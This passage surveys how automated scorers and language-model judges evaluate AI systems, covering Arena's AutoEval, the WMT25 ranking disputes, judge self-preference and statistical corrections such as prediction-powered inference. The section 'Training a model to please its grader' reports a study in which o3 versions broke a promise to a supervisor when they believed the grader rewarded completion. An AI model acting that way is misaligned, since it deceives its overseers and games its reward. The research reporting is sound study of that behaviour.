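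Their own combinations of metrics are further evidence that optimisation can work. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and keeping the one with the best average rank lowered the human penalty from 1.52 to 1.27. In the selection example, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the quality of the output chosen from 16 candidates from 1.25 to 1.58. If the scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, quality would reach only 1.35, so adding a metric with different weaknesses should help more than adding a similar one.

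A scorer trained on a large, recent set of human choices can also work. In October 2026, Arena described a method for training image generators using both 5 million votes from its site and rewards for meeting explicit criteria. After this training, FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, rose to second place in Arena's live ranking, which is based on new human votes. The new votes came from the same site as the training votes, so the result shows that the images pleased Arena's users. A panel that cared more about anatomical accuracy, for example, might rank the model differently.

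The successful experiments started with clumsy outputs, used several metrics with different weaknesses, or had many relevant human votes. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time with human raters, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A developer who optimises towards a metric still needs people to rate the optimised outputs.

### Training a model to please its grader

In the experiments above, selection or training found the scorer's errors by trial, so the system producing the outputs did not need to know what the scorer rewarded. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate a scorer deliberately. People can also manipulate a language-model judge, by writing text designed to get a high score regardless of its quality.

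*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that follows its grader acts like one that follows its users whenever the grader and users favour the same behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the opposite.

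Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version's honesty thus depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Harmless style choices, such as quotation marks, showed the same trend when averaged over 14 coding tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and involved no grader, the models' responses changed comparatively little over the training run. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

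These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the released model. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke the promise less often than the same version had before reading them. That could lower both rates but would not by itself explain why the gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 points.

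## Automated scoring in public rankings

Public rankings allow a direct comparison of automated scores and human votes because both cover the same systems. On the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), simulated votes have put new chatbots in almost the same order as human votes, although the evidence is weaker for closely matched models. At WMT's 2025 translation competition, automatic metrics put one system first in nearly every language pair, but people ranked it well below the best. Developers can also optimize for human votes by testing many versions of a model or tuning its style to please voters.

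### Simulated votes on Arena

A new model needs days to collect enough human votes for a score. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which produces a provisional score in under an hour. It relies on a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site and works in four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts from its live comparisons, along with an answer that another model gave to each.
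2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a fractional vote. If the new model's answer scores 2.1 and the other scores 1.3, the new model gets 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69 of a vote and its opponent gets 0.31.
4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes for all the other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

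The new model's score therefore depends entirely on simulated votes, while its opponents' scores are based on human votes. The leaderboard labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. According to Arena, the reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models used as judges.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and always did when they differed by more than 15.

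These are small gaps. Arena uses a scale like that of chess ratings, on which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A 10-point lead therefore means winning 51.4% of votes. But if the 90% figure pools all pairs more than 10 points apart, AutoEval could still do poorly on pairs just over that threshold. For example, if 90 out of 100 pooled pairs are more than 15 points apart, AutoEval could get the other ten wrong and still be right 90% of the time.

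A high correlation across all new models is also weak evidence that AutoEval can rank models of similar quality. Suppose AutoEval's scores differ from the human scores by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the models' human scores have a standard deviation of 25. The correlation is then 25 / √(25² + 5²) = 0.98, the same as Arena reported. The table shows how often AutoEval would order two models correctly if its errors on them are independent.

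| Lead in points | Stronger model's share of votes | AutoEval picks the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 61% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 76% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 92% |
| 15 | 52.2% | 98% |

These assumptions also roughly reproduce Arena's accuracy figures. Among leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation would fall to 5 / √(5² + 5²), or about 0.7. Human votes could not reliably order many of these models either, because Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable. AutoEval therefore looks useful for choosing which of many candidates to test fully, one of the uses Arena suggests, but not for deciding which of two leading models is better.

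More simulated votes would not solve this problem if the remaining error is a bias towards particular models. Overrating one model's answers by 0.03 on the reward model's scale would raise its Arena score by about 5 points, however many prompts Arena used. The reward model also has to stay accurate as voters' expectations change and as new models' answers differ in increasingly subtle ways. Arena's test covered only models released within about three months of the end of the training data.

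Arena evaluated its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. In June 2026 it announced annualized revenue of $100 million. Outsiders could check the result by saving each AutoEval score when it appears and comparing it with the later score from human votes. Even a perfect match would show only that AutoEval predicts what Arena's voters prefer, including any wrong answers they like.

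### Judges that are also contestants

Leading chatbots compete on Arena's leaderboard, so using them to cast the simulated votes would have meant having them judge their own responses. In September 2026 Arena reported that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses.

A difference of that size could change a ranking substantially. If voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time against opponents that all had the same rating, a judge that chose them 70% more often would choose them 68% of the time. On Arena's scale, that would raise the model's score by about 200 points.

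However, comparing judges with voters does not isolate self-preference, because a judge's own answer may be better, or the judge may overrate answers containing the kinds of mistakes it makes, whichever model wrote them. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used, which replaces the judge's inferior answer with another model's, would show how much of the 70% comes from a judge favouring its own answers. Whatever the cause, using contestants as leaderboard judges would give them an advantage they don't get from human voters.

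### Translation systems ranked by metrics, then by people

WMT's organisers first published an automatic ranking of the translation systems in their 2025 competition, then replaced it with one based on professional annotators' ratings. They had warned in the *Preliminary Ranking* that the automatic scores might favour systems tuned with metrics.

For most language pairs, the automatic ranking combined five scores. Two came from GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which judged the translations without seeing a reference translation. The other three came from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET and COMETKiwi. The organisers put the five scores on a common scale and averaged them with equal weights.

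They hoped that combining different kinds of scorer would limit the advantage of tuned systems, but acknowledged two problems. The trained metrics' scores often correlate with one another, so averaging them may not remove a shared error. Some teams had also used the same judging method as a reward when training their systems.

The automatic and human rankings disagreed most about Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that it came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. People rated it considerably lower than the top systems. In the human ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still strong for its size, and was among the winners in ten language pairs when compared only with other small,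 open systems.

The table compares automatic and human results for some of the systems whose positions differed between the two rankings, along with Shy-hunyuan-MT's best human result. The automatic ranking here includes only systems that people also rated. A range in the human column means the ratings did not determine an exact position.

| System | Translation from English into | Automatic position | Human rank | Relevant tuning or selection listed by the organisers |
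|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Korean | 1 | 1–3 | preference tuning |
| CommandA-WMT | Czech | 3 | 5–6 | preference tuning, MBR |
| Yandex | Russian | 4 | 8–10 | preference tuning |
| Laniqo | Estonian | 8 | 12–17 | preference tuning, MBR, quality estimation |
| KIKIS | Japanese | 6 | 13–16 | none |
| GemTrans | Italian | 5 | 1–4 | reinforcement learning |
| Command A | Egyptian Arabic | 15 | 3 | none |
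| IRB-MT | Egyptian Arabic | 17 | 7 | none |

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and quality estimation both use a metric to choose among candidate translations. Preference tuning trains a system on pairs of better and worse translations. A metric often determines which is better, but the organisers' list does not identify who or what made the choice for each system. Shy-hunyuan-MT had preference tuning, but the list does not show whether that tuning targeted the metrics in the automatic ranking.

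The organisers' warning fits most of these cases, but KIKIS fell at least seven places with no metric-based method listed, and GemTrans rose after reinforcement learning. The table also understates the falls, because the human column gives each system's best result in any language pair.

A system's human and automated rankings can also differ because the metrics handle a language badly, as they did with Egyptian Arabic. The GPT-4.1 judge scored Command A at 80.0, level with Claude 4 for third place and five points above Shy-hunyuan-MT. People also ranked Command A third. But XCOMET gave it 0.238 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388, and the other two trained metrics also favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT. Some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The judges' prompt named the target language, which may have helped them detect this, so Command A's rise in the human ranking may have more to do with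 dialect than with other systems' tuning.

In Icelandic, the judges made a different mistake by scoring some machine translations above the professional reference translation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people scored the reference 20 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation, whereas the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 87.6 and the reference about 80. Command A also scored the reference below several machine translations, but its developers had not optimised it for Icelandic. An automatic ranking that included the reference would have led readers to conclude that machines outperformed professional translators in Icelandic.

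The automatic ranking also affected the human ranking, because it determined which systems people rated. The organisers could not collect human ratings for every entry, so they first chose the eight small, open systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring systems of any kind, usually up to 18 in all. For the systems left out, the automatic rank became the official result. IRB-MT ranked 22nd of 37 systems on the automatic score for Egyptian Arabic, so people would not have rated it if the organisers had simply taken the top 18. Llama 4 Maverick came one place below it and received no human ratings. If the metrics underrated that system too, the error remained in the official ranking.

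None of this measures the effect of tuning by itself, because teams chose their own methods, and a team that used MBR also differed from other teams in its base model, training data and budget. A controlled test would enter two versions of a system that differ only in tuning and have people rate both. Kovacs and colleagues came close by having people rate translations chosen in different ways from the same candidates.

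### Testing many versions on human voters

Human votes avoid the errors of automated scorers, but developers can optimise for them too. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model on its voters, then release the best one. In 2025 critics argued that this inflates scores and favours large companies, which can test more versions.

Some inflation is unavoidable, because the version with the highest score was probably lucky. Critics pointed out that one model, submitted to Arena twice, scored 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the difference was well within the margins of error, which were about 20 to 27 points. This is a fair defence of the scores, but margins that wide also mean that a developer could gain points by submitting identical copies and keeping the best result.

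The gain from testing several versions and keeping the highest score depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena estimates about 11 points for the same case. Critics had simulated gains of more than 100 points, but Arena objected that they had chosen the variation between versions arbitrarily.

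A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6% of votes against the lower-rated model, but at the top of the leaderboard that gap could span several places. Huang and colleagues found that, in one case, removing two votes changed which model came first.

Arena says that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and an 11-point advantage from luck, another 2,000 votes would reduce it to about 7 points, provided the old votes still count. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

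New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. Suppose the 50 versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring version would then be about 43 points better than average, and its score would overstate this by only about 4 points. That 43-point advantage would remain however many people voted.

Arena and its critics disagree about whether such a lead reflects a real improvement. Arena says it does, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena's view is reasonable if its voters want what other users want. If they have unusual tastes or overlook factual errors, repeated testing finds the version that appeals most to those voters. Ratings from a separate panel could reveal this problem, which more votes from the same people would only repeat.

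Arena also rejects the charge of favouritism, saying that its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows. Equal rules still give an advantage to companies that can afford to build 50 versions. But large companies may also make better models, so their high scores are not evidence that private testing caused them.

Critics also cited an experiment in which training on data from Arena improved results by 112%. Arena pointed out that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, with no human votes. The result shows that training on this data can greatly improve a model's score from an automated judge, but not how much it would improve the model's ranking in human votes.

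### Llama 4 and adjustments to the votes

In April 2025 Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The votes behind that score were for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which tended to write long, chatty answers with many emoji. The version that Meta had released to the public came 32nd when it entered the ranking soon afterwards.

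Style alone may not explain the 30-place gap, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Arena could measure the effect of style by having one model write the same content in a plain style and a chatty style, then asking voters to compare each with the same opponents.

Without such experiments, Arena uses a statistical adjustment. It adds differences in style, such as length and the use of headings, bold text and lists, to the Bradley–Terry model:

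P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b × difference in style))

The model estimates *b* and the strengths together from all the votes. If A leads B by 40 points and its longer answers account for 25 of them, the adjusted lead is 15. The adjustment reduces the benefit of padding an answer but, like AlpacaEval's length correction, it can also remove points that an AI model earned with useful detail. It cannot correct for habits that Arena doesn't measure, such as flattering the user.

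Adjusting for style does not correct for confident, well-presented mistakes. In July 2026, Arena therefore introduced a leaderboard that accounts for both voters' preferences and the factual accuracy of responses. This could stop a model from rising in the ranking through false claims that voters miss. It also makes the ranking depend on how accurately people or programs can check the facts, and on how large the penalty for a factual error should be. Votes alone cannot settle the size of the penalty, because a user looking for medical information may want a much larger one than a user asking for a bedtime story.

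## Correcting automated scores with a few human ratings

Researchers can use an automated scorer to reduce the number of human ratings they need without assuming its scores are accurate. They have people rate a small random sample of outputs, measure the scorer's error on that sample, and use it to correct the scorer's results on the rest. The corrected result is right on average however biased the scorer is, but the reduction in human ratings is modest. When the scorer is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, the correction can at best halve the number of ratings needed.

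Ordinary margins of error don't account for a judge's bias. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that changing the judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark moved Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and its rank from second to eighth, although the published margins were only 2 to 2.5 points.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions, and tried it on data from fields such as genomics and astronomy. To compare two AI systems, A and B, researchers take four steps:

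1. An automated scorer rates both systems' answers to a large set of prompts.
2. People and the scorer both rate the systems' answers to a small random sample of prompts from the same source.
3. The researchers subtract the human lead on the sample from the scorer's lead on it. The result is the scorer's error.
4. They subtract this error from the scorer's lead on the large set.

Suppose the scorer puts A ahead by 0.30 points on 10,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts, it puts A ahead by 0.28, while people put A ahead by 0.10. The scorer's error is 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18, so the corrected lead is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12.

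The human ratings alone give A a lead of 0.10, but that figure depends on which 200 prompts the researchers happened to draw. The scorer gave A a lead 0.02 smaller on those prompts than on the other 10,000, a hint that the sample was slightly unfavourable to A. The correction therefore adds 0.02 to the lead from the human ratings.

The method works because the scorer's average error on a random sample has the same expected value as its average error elsewhere, whatever the cause. If the scorer overrates long answers and A writes them, this raises A's lead by about the same amount in the human-rated sample as in the rest. However, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If developers had revised the judge's prompt until its scores matched the 200 human ratings, its error would be smaller on the rated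 sample than elsewhere, and they would subtract too little.

### The tuning weight

A poor scorer can make the corrected estimate noisier than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the scorer contributes:

corrected lead = human lead on the sample + λ × (scorer's lead on the large set − scorer's lead on the sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the scorer, and setting λ = 1 gives the four-step method. Both leads in the brackets estimate the same quantity, so their difference averages zero over repeated samples. This makes the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, and λ affects only the noise.

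To find the best λ, researchers take the difference between A's and B's scores on each prompt, once from people and once from the scorer. When the large set is much bigger than the sample, the noise is lowest at

λ = covariance of the human and scorer differences / variance of the scorer differences

If both kinds of difference in the example have a standard deviation of 1 point and their correlation is 0.6, the best λ is about 0.6.

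| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, 10,000 prompts | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.25 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.22 |

The scorer's own interval is the narrowest, but it is centered on a biased estimate. Giving the scorer full weight barely improves on the human ratings alone here, and would make the estimate worse if the correlation were below 0.5. The weight also adjusts for scale, so a metric that runs from 0 to 1 can correct ratings that run from 0 to 100.

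### How many ratings a metric saves

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, in which people had rated every translation. For each pair of systems, they repeatedly kept the human ratings for 20 to 200 passages and hid those for another 800. They then checked whether the estimates matched the difference between the two systems' scores in the full human data.

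One of the metrics, GEMBA, prompts a language model for a score. The 95% intervals calculated from GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, though MetricX narrowed them much more.

Gao and colleagues also propose ranking metrics by how many human ratings they save. For one pair of systems, the share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences, because a well-tuned correction removes the variance in human scores that the metric can predict. The metric's saving ratio is the average of this share over all pairs of systems.

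| Correlation of score differences | Ratings saved | Passages to rate instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 640 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 360 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

These figures apply when the metric scores far more passages than people rate. With 200 passages rated by people and 800 scored only by the metric, a correlation of 0.6 lowers the variance by 29% instead of 36%.

A judge that ranks systems well can still save few human ratings, because the saving depends on how well it tracks differences on individual items. In the WMT data, the saving ratio ranked metrics quite differently from soft pairwise accuracy and the other system-level measures. Because the ratio uses the squared correlation, which has no sign, it could also be high for a metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher. Such a metric would be harmful if used without the correction, but useful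 with it.

The choice of passages can matter more than the choice of metric. When people rated the two systems on different passages instead of the same ones, the variance of the corrected estimate rose by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. In simulations with very small samples, the usual significance test for the corrected difference sometimes produced too many false positives because it relies on rough estimates of the variance. Gao and colleagues offer a test based on random shuffling as a more reliable alternative.

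### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat the correction with the best λ when outputs are either right or wrong, the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, and the true labels come from a random sample. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated system's answers, the squared correlation is at most one half. The correction then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human ratings, even if the judge scores millions of outputs.

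To see why, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100 answers. The judge makes ten errors while looking for ten wrong answers. The saving depends on which errors it makes:

| The judge's ten errors | Correlation with the truth | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten correct answers | 0.67 | 44% |
| Rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones | 0.44 | 20% |
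| Accepts all ten wrong answers | none | 0% |

The first case is the best for the researchers because the judge catches every wrong answer. But only half of the 20 answers it rejects are wrong, so people still have to find out which. In the last case the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts contain no information, even though they agree with the truth 90% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of human ratings that the correction could save for several judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. It was less than half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. They also cite earlier applications in which the correction rarely did more than adding 50% more human ratings would, which is equivalent to needing a third fewer ratings. A 2018 study that corrected older text metrics gained only about 10%.

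The limit no longer holds when the judge is more accurate than the system it grades. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, correcting its scores could be as useful as having up to four times as many human ratings. The judge may be more accurate when a large model grades a small one, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. None of this helps much with a new model that is better than every available judge.

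The premise also fails in many chatbot comparisons, where a system's score is its win rate. An evenly matched system wins 50% of the time, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The savings can still be small, because a judge that errs equally often in both directions must agree with people on more than 85% of comparisons to save over half the human ratings.

### Correcting with known error rates

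An older correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the share of answers that really are correct. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of the incorrect ones, the share it accepts overall is

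p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample of answers that people have checked. Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If the judge accepts 60% of system A's answers, A's true accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. If the judge accepts 78% of B's answers, B's true accuracy is 80%. The judge's acceptance rates rank the systems correctly but show a gap of 18 points instead of 30.

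The Rogan–Gladen correction can remain valid when the new answers are better or worse overall than the checked ones, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both. For example, if people checked only answers from system A and the judge overrated A by 10 points, a prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 would subtract 10 points from the judge's 78% score for system B and give 68%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 80%.

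A judge's error rates often differ between systems. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both A and B, but rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's, because B's mistakes are more convincing. If A's true accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%, the judge accepts 66% of A's answers and 70% of B's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 60% for A and 67% for B, which widens B's false lead from 4 points to 7.

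Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where a shared correction gave the less accurate of two models the higher score, with high confidence. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by this number, so a value as small as 0.09 also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, but this requires many of the human labels that sharing would save.

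The Rogan–Gladen correction also has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference when the random samples are large, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. The judge then has to be right more than 85% of the time before the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the average of the human labels. At 85% accuracy, prediction-powered inference with the best λ would already halve the number of human labels needed.

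Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the judges was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using the human votes directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for judges.

### Prediction intervals for judge-based ratings

A developer may have no human ratings of a new model but many of older ones. Kargi and Salinas use the older models to estimate how far a judge-based rating could be from one based on human votes. For 55 Arena models, they calculated the difference between the two ratings and divided it by the standard error of the judge-based rating. If 90% of the models are within four standard errors, for example, a new model with a judge-based rating of 1300 and a standard error of 15 gets an interval of 1240 to 1360.

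When the judges' verdicts were counted only as wins, ties and losses, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. Even the 132-point interval is too wide to separate leading models. Against an opponent rated at the centre of that interval, the model would win 41% of votes if its true rating were at the bottom and 59% if it were at the top.

Most of these judges ranked the models well but exaggerated the differences between them, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas reduced the exaggeration by turning the judge's scores into probabilities of winning, so that a win by 9 to 8 counts for less than a win by 8 to 2. This lowered the average error to 17.9 points, from a range of 27.5 to 63.4, and narrowed the intervals.

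The intervals are reliable only if the new model resembles the older ones. With simple wins and losses, the judges' errors depended on how strong a model was, so an interval based on 55 older models could easily miss the human rating of a model stronger than all of them.

### Deciding whether a judge may replace a rater

Some researchers want to replace human raters altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to test whether a model can acceptably replace a human rater. The test requires at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 items.

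Suppose three experts have rated the items. The researchers set the first expert's ratings aside and check, item by item, whether the model or that expert comes closer to the other two experts' ratings. A tie counts for both. Say the model is at least as close on 80% of items and the expert on 85%, a shortfall of 5 points for the model. Because models are cheaper, the test allows a shortfall of up to 20 points against experts, or 10 against crowd workers. A significance test checks whether the shortfall is reliably below the limit. The researchers repeat this for each expert, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

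Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some form of prompting on every dataset except MT-Bench. Results also varied within a dataset. When rating images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that does not require the same people to rate every item. The test replaces one of three human ratings per item with the model's, and checks that disagreement among the three rises by no more than 10%. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, the models passed 35% of the time, or 47% with the best prompt for each combination. On a set of images with known labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

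Passing the test means little when the raters hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the raters' Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, alpha was below 0.2.

Neither test checks whether a judge's errors favour particular systems. A judge that scores one developer's style slightly too high could pass as a substitute for a single rater and still rank that developer's system first when scores are averaged over thousands of outputs.

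### Errors that no correction removes

All these methods treat the human ratings as correct. Prediction-powered inference estimates how the same kind of rater would have rated all the outputs, including any mistakes those raters share. For example, the original crowd ratings from WMT's 2020 Chinese–English competition matched the professionals' ranking no better than chance. Correcting a metric with those ratings would have reproduced the crowd's order with narrower confidence intervals.

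The corrections also fail if the scorer's errors change after people have rated the sample. Suppose that in the first example, A's developers train it to score higher on the scorer, raising A's automated lead from 0.30 to 0.50 without improving its answers. Subtracting the old error of 0.18 gives A a lead of 0.32, but the correct figure is still about 0.12. Updating the judge model or using a new kind of prompt can also change the errors. Researchers can't detect these changes from the old ratings, so they need people to rate a new random sample whenever the systems, the judge or the prompts change.
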